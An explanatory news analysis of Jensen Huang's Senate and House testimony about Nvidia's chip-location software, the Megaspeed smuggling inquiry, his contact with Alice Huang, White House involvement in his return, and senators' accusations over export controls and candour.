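Nvidia outlined location software of this kind in December 2025. A customer installs a program that reports on the condition of its chips, and Nvidia's servers estimate each chip's location by timing messages. Each chip identifies itself with a cryptographic key built into the hardware, which makes it difficult to fake its replies from another country.

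The system depends on customers agreeing to use it, which is a weakness. Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A smuggler would not install the software. If every buyer had to run it, Nvidia could treat any chip that had not reported within a month of delivery as suspicious and send someone to look. While the software remains voluntary, a chip that has not reported may just belong to a bank that does not want its supplier monitoring its computers.

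Fleet Intelligence would therefore have done little about Megaspeed's boxes unless Nvidia had made it a condition of sale. Huang instead stressed that no company can stop smuggling alone and that industry and government must work together. He is right that Nvidia cannot search cargo at an airport, but it could require Fleet Intelligence in its sales terms without waiting for Congress, though it might lose some customers.

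He also announced changes to Nvidia's security staff, including a new vice president of global intelligence. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. That gives security more weight in the company, but it is an awkward remedy for a scandal in which Huang himself was the suspected target. A chief security officer who wanted to warn the directors about Huang's travel or companions would have to bypass his own boss.

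### What he said about Alice Huang

Huang wrote in his Senate statement, "I never provided sensitive or confidential information to her." He had made the same denial in his opening statement to the House, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). He wrote that he had not believed she was a spy or an intelligence asset. He also said he had never received a defensive briefing (a government warning that a foreign service may be targeting someone) about her. This is consistent with reports that officials warned the president and one another but not Nvidia.

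The denial covers what he gave her but doesn't rule out that she took information herself. According to the House majority's summary on the night of the interview, Alice Huang had unmonitored access in China, at least once, to devices of his that held sensitive company information, including a smartphone and a PC. When the chairs released the transcript three days later, they wrote more cautiously that she "could have had access". There is no evidence that she opened the devices, but a trained agent may need only a few minutes with an unlocked phone, and the owner may never notice. Teter told the House, "I don't know what Jensen was thinking" about his decision to take personal devices to China.

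A forensic examination might find traces of copying or spyware if Huang still has the devices. It would be much better evidence than his denial, which could be sincere even if he had lost company secrets.

Huang told the House that he was in "sporadic" communication with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months before the interview. The affair may not have lasted that whole time, but *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he continued it after Nvidia blacklisted her company.

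| When | Jensen and Alice Huang | Nvidia, Megaspeed and the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | In "sporadic" contact, by his account | She resigns as Megaspeed's managing director, on paper |
| 2024 | Still in contact | Commerce opens its inquiry; Megaspeed's largest known deliveries begin |
| May–June 2025 | Still in contact | Commerce requests Nvidia's sales records and interviews her; Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed |
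| August 2025 | Still in contact | Teter emails the Commerce investigators; she leaves Megaspeed, according to the company |
| May 2026 | Probably still in contact | Officials reportedly circulate a memo calling her a spy |
| A few months before December 2026 | Contact ends | The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed |

Huang had a serious conflict of interest because he was in touch with Alice Huang throughout Megaspeed's known buying spree, the Commerce inquiry and Nvidia's decision to cut Megaspeed off. He could have told the directors at any point, and they could then have had someone else handle the account.

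How serious the conflict was depends partly on her position at Megaspeed, and accounts of that differ. Teter told a White House official that she was "not as important" there as she made out, according to Stanciuc. Singapore says that she played down her role (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Both could be right, because she had reason to look important to a supplier and unimportant to investigators.

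The dates do not show that Huang favoured Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to it while the two were still in contact, which is some evidence against favouritism, especially if he approved the decision, as Teter says. The dates also do not show that he warned her about the Commerce inquiry. He could have, because Nvidia knew in May 2025 that investigators wanted its records, but she learned of the inquiry from the investigators a month later. To find out whether he warned her, investigators would need the pair's messages from those few weeks, some of which Huang may have deleted.

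### Trump's calls and Vance's offer

Huang testified that President Trump called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to give the board assurances about Huang's return. Earlier accounts of the negotiations came largely from anonymous sources and from Trump, who had an interest in taking credit. Huang also had an interest in how the events were portrayed, but he was under oath, and the White House could contradict his account of the conversations.

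Huang's account of the assurances differs slightly from Trump's. Trump said the directors had asked for one on national security, whereas Huang said Vance offered to provide them. Vance may have offered first and the directors then accepted. The order matters in judging the board. Directors who ask the government about a security risk are doing their job, but it is much harder for them to treat the answer as independent advice if the vice president approaches them with officials ready to vouch for a candidate the president wants.

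### The senators' challenges

Britt asked why Huang favoured selling any chips to China when he accepted that Beijing was a threat. He replied that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government allowed it. She called this "totally unacceptable" and blamed his mistakes on arrogance rather than naivety.

In the House, Huang had said that it would be good for America to sell Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia has begun shipping their successor, Vera Rubin, so Blackwell now counts as "older", though it is far more powerful than anything China is currently allowed to buy. If Washington adopted his principle without a fixed limit on performance, China would always be allowed to buy chips one generation behind the best.

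Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent computing power to customers who may have links to China's military. Huang said it was hard to identify such users because "obviously they're not my customers". This is a fair description of the business but a weak defence of how Nvidia ran it, because Nvidia can ask a buyer who its tenants will be even though it cannot see who logs in to the buyer's data centre. In early November, according to the Financial Times, Nvidia was already doing something similar by limiting how much some partners could rent to Chinese companies.

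Scott asked Huang to be "full throated" in support of export control bills that Republican senators wanted to add to the annual defence bill. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang had successfully lobbied to remove similar provisions a year earlier. Huang had conceded in the House that the country needed strong licensing rules for advanced chips. Senators will be able to judge that concession by what Nvidia's lobbyists do before the vote.

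Warren also made the harshest accusation of the day, that Huang had "repeatedly lied" to the public and investors. She gave several examples, and the evidence for them varies:

- Huang's claim on 29 October that his dealings with Alice Huang were "all completely normal" was false, and he must have known it.
- His statement in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion was wrong when he made it. Singapore had charged three men three months earlier over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and The New York Times had described a smuggling trade in 2024. He may have meant only that Nvidia had found no evidence itself.
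- His claim to have counted Megaspeed's chips was misleading if Nvidia never got to see inside the boxes, but he could have been repeating what his staff told him.
- Warren said he had dismissed the risk of China's military getting Nvidia's chips while the company sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to military companies. Many of Nvidia's past sales to China were lawful, and Huang told the House he was not aware that the Chinese military used its chips.

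Nvidia said after the hearing that Huang had "made clear" that it complies with export control laws. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, focused on what Huang had told Nvidia's directors. Huang said he "did not volunteer" his affairs to them and that they had not asked him directly until recently. "I don't believe a single word that you say," Ricketts told him. Huang's answer supports the reports that the directors lost confidence in him because of what he had kept from them. Nvidia's code makes employees responsible for reporting a possible conflict of interest whether or not anyone asks, so his answer does not excuse him.
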